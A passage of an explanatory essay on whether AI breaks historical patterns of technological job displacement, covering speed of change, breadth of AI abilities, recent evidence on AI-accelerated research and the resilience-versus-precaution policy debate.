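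Other researchers think AI breaks the pattern. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up dramatically. The wider argument is mainly that AI differs from earlier technologies in its speed, its breadth and its ability to improve itself.

Speed matters because an occupation can shrink through retirement if the change is slow. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of an occupation's workers retire each year. When demand for their work halves over 20 years, half of them retire, and nobody has to lose a job as long as firms stop hiring. When demand halves over five years, only 12.5% retire, and another 37.5% have to find different work. The bootmakers had decades to adjust. METR's August note quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who could still remark in April 2025 that AI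 models had not "made a single new discovery". The note also listed six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward, as open. One of the six, the Riemann hypothesis, was resolved three months later.

The breadth of AI's abilities matters because displaced workers have always needed other work to move into. New kinds of work eventually raised British wages after 1840, and Esposito and Zhang cite research estimating that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. If an AI system could learn each new job as fast as people invented it, new jobs would no longer make workers scarce, and the economy would move towards the case Ricardo described in 1821, in which machines did everything that labour could. AI cannot yet do this, particularly in physical work. We cannot tell from the historical record what would happen if it could, because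 earlier machines such as the power loom, which could only weave, never came close to doing all kinds of work.

The evidence on AI self-improvement is recent and mixed. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up likely came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A month earlier, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress and said that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

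Faster research does not by itself refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because their argument is mainly about the later stages, when hospitals, schools and employers have to change. The disagreement is about whether AI will eventually do the adapting too, by redesigning work, training staff and running trials. If it can, adaptation could take years instead of decades. But if people still have to approve and live with each change, they will set the pace, as factory owners did when they kept using their old shafts because the buildings still worked.

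Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning policies that limit the damage when something goes wrong, over drastic steps against dangers that nobody can yet measure. People who expect rapid self-improvement reply that the worst harm could arrive before a study is finished, and that an irreversible failure would leave no chance to learn from it. The eight transitions can't settle this disagreement, because people were able to go back after each one. Hospitals returned to open surgery, for example, and share prices recovered the same afternoon.
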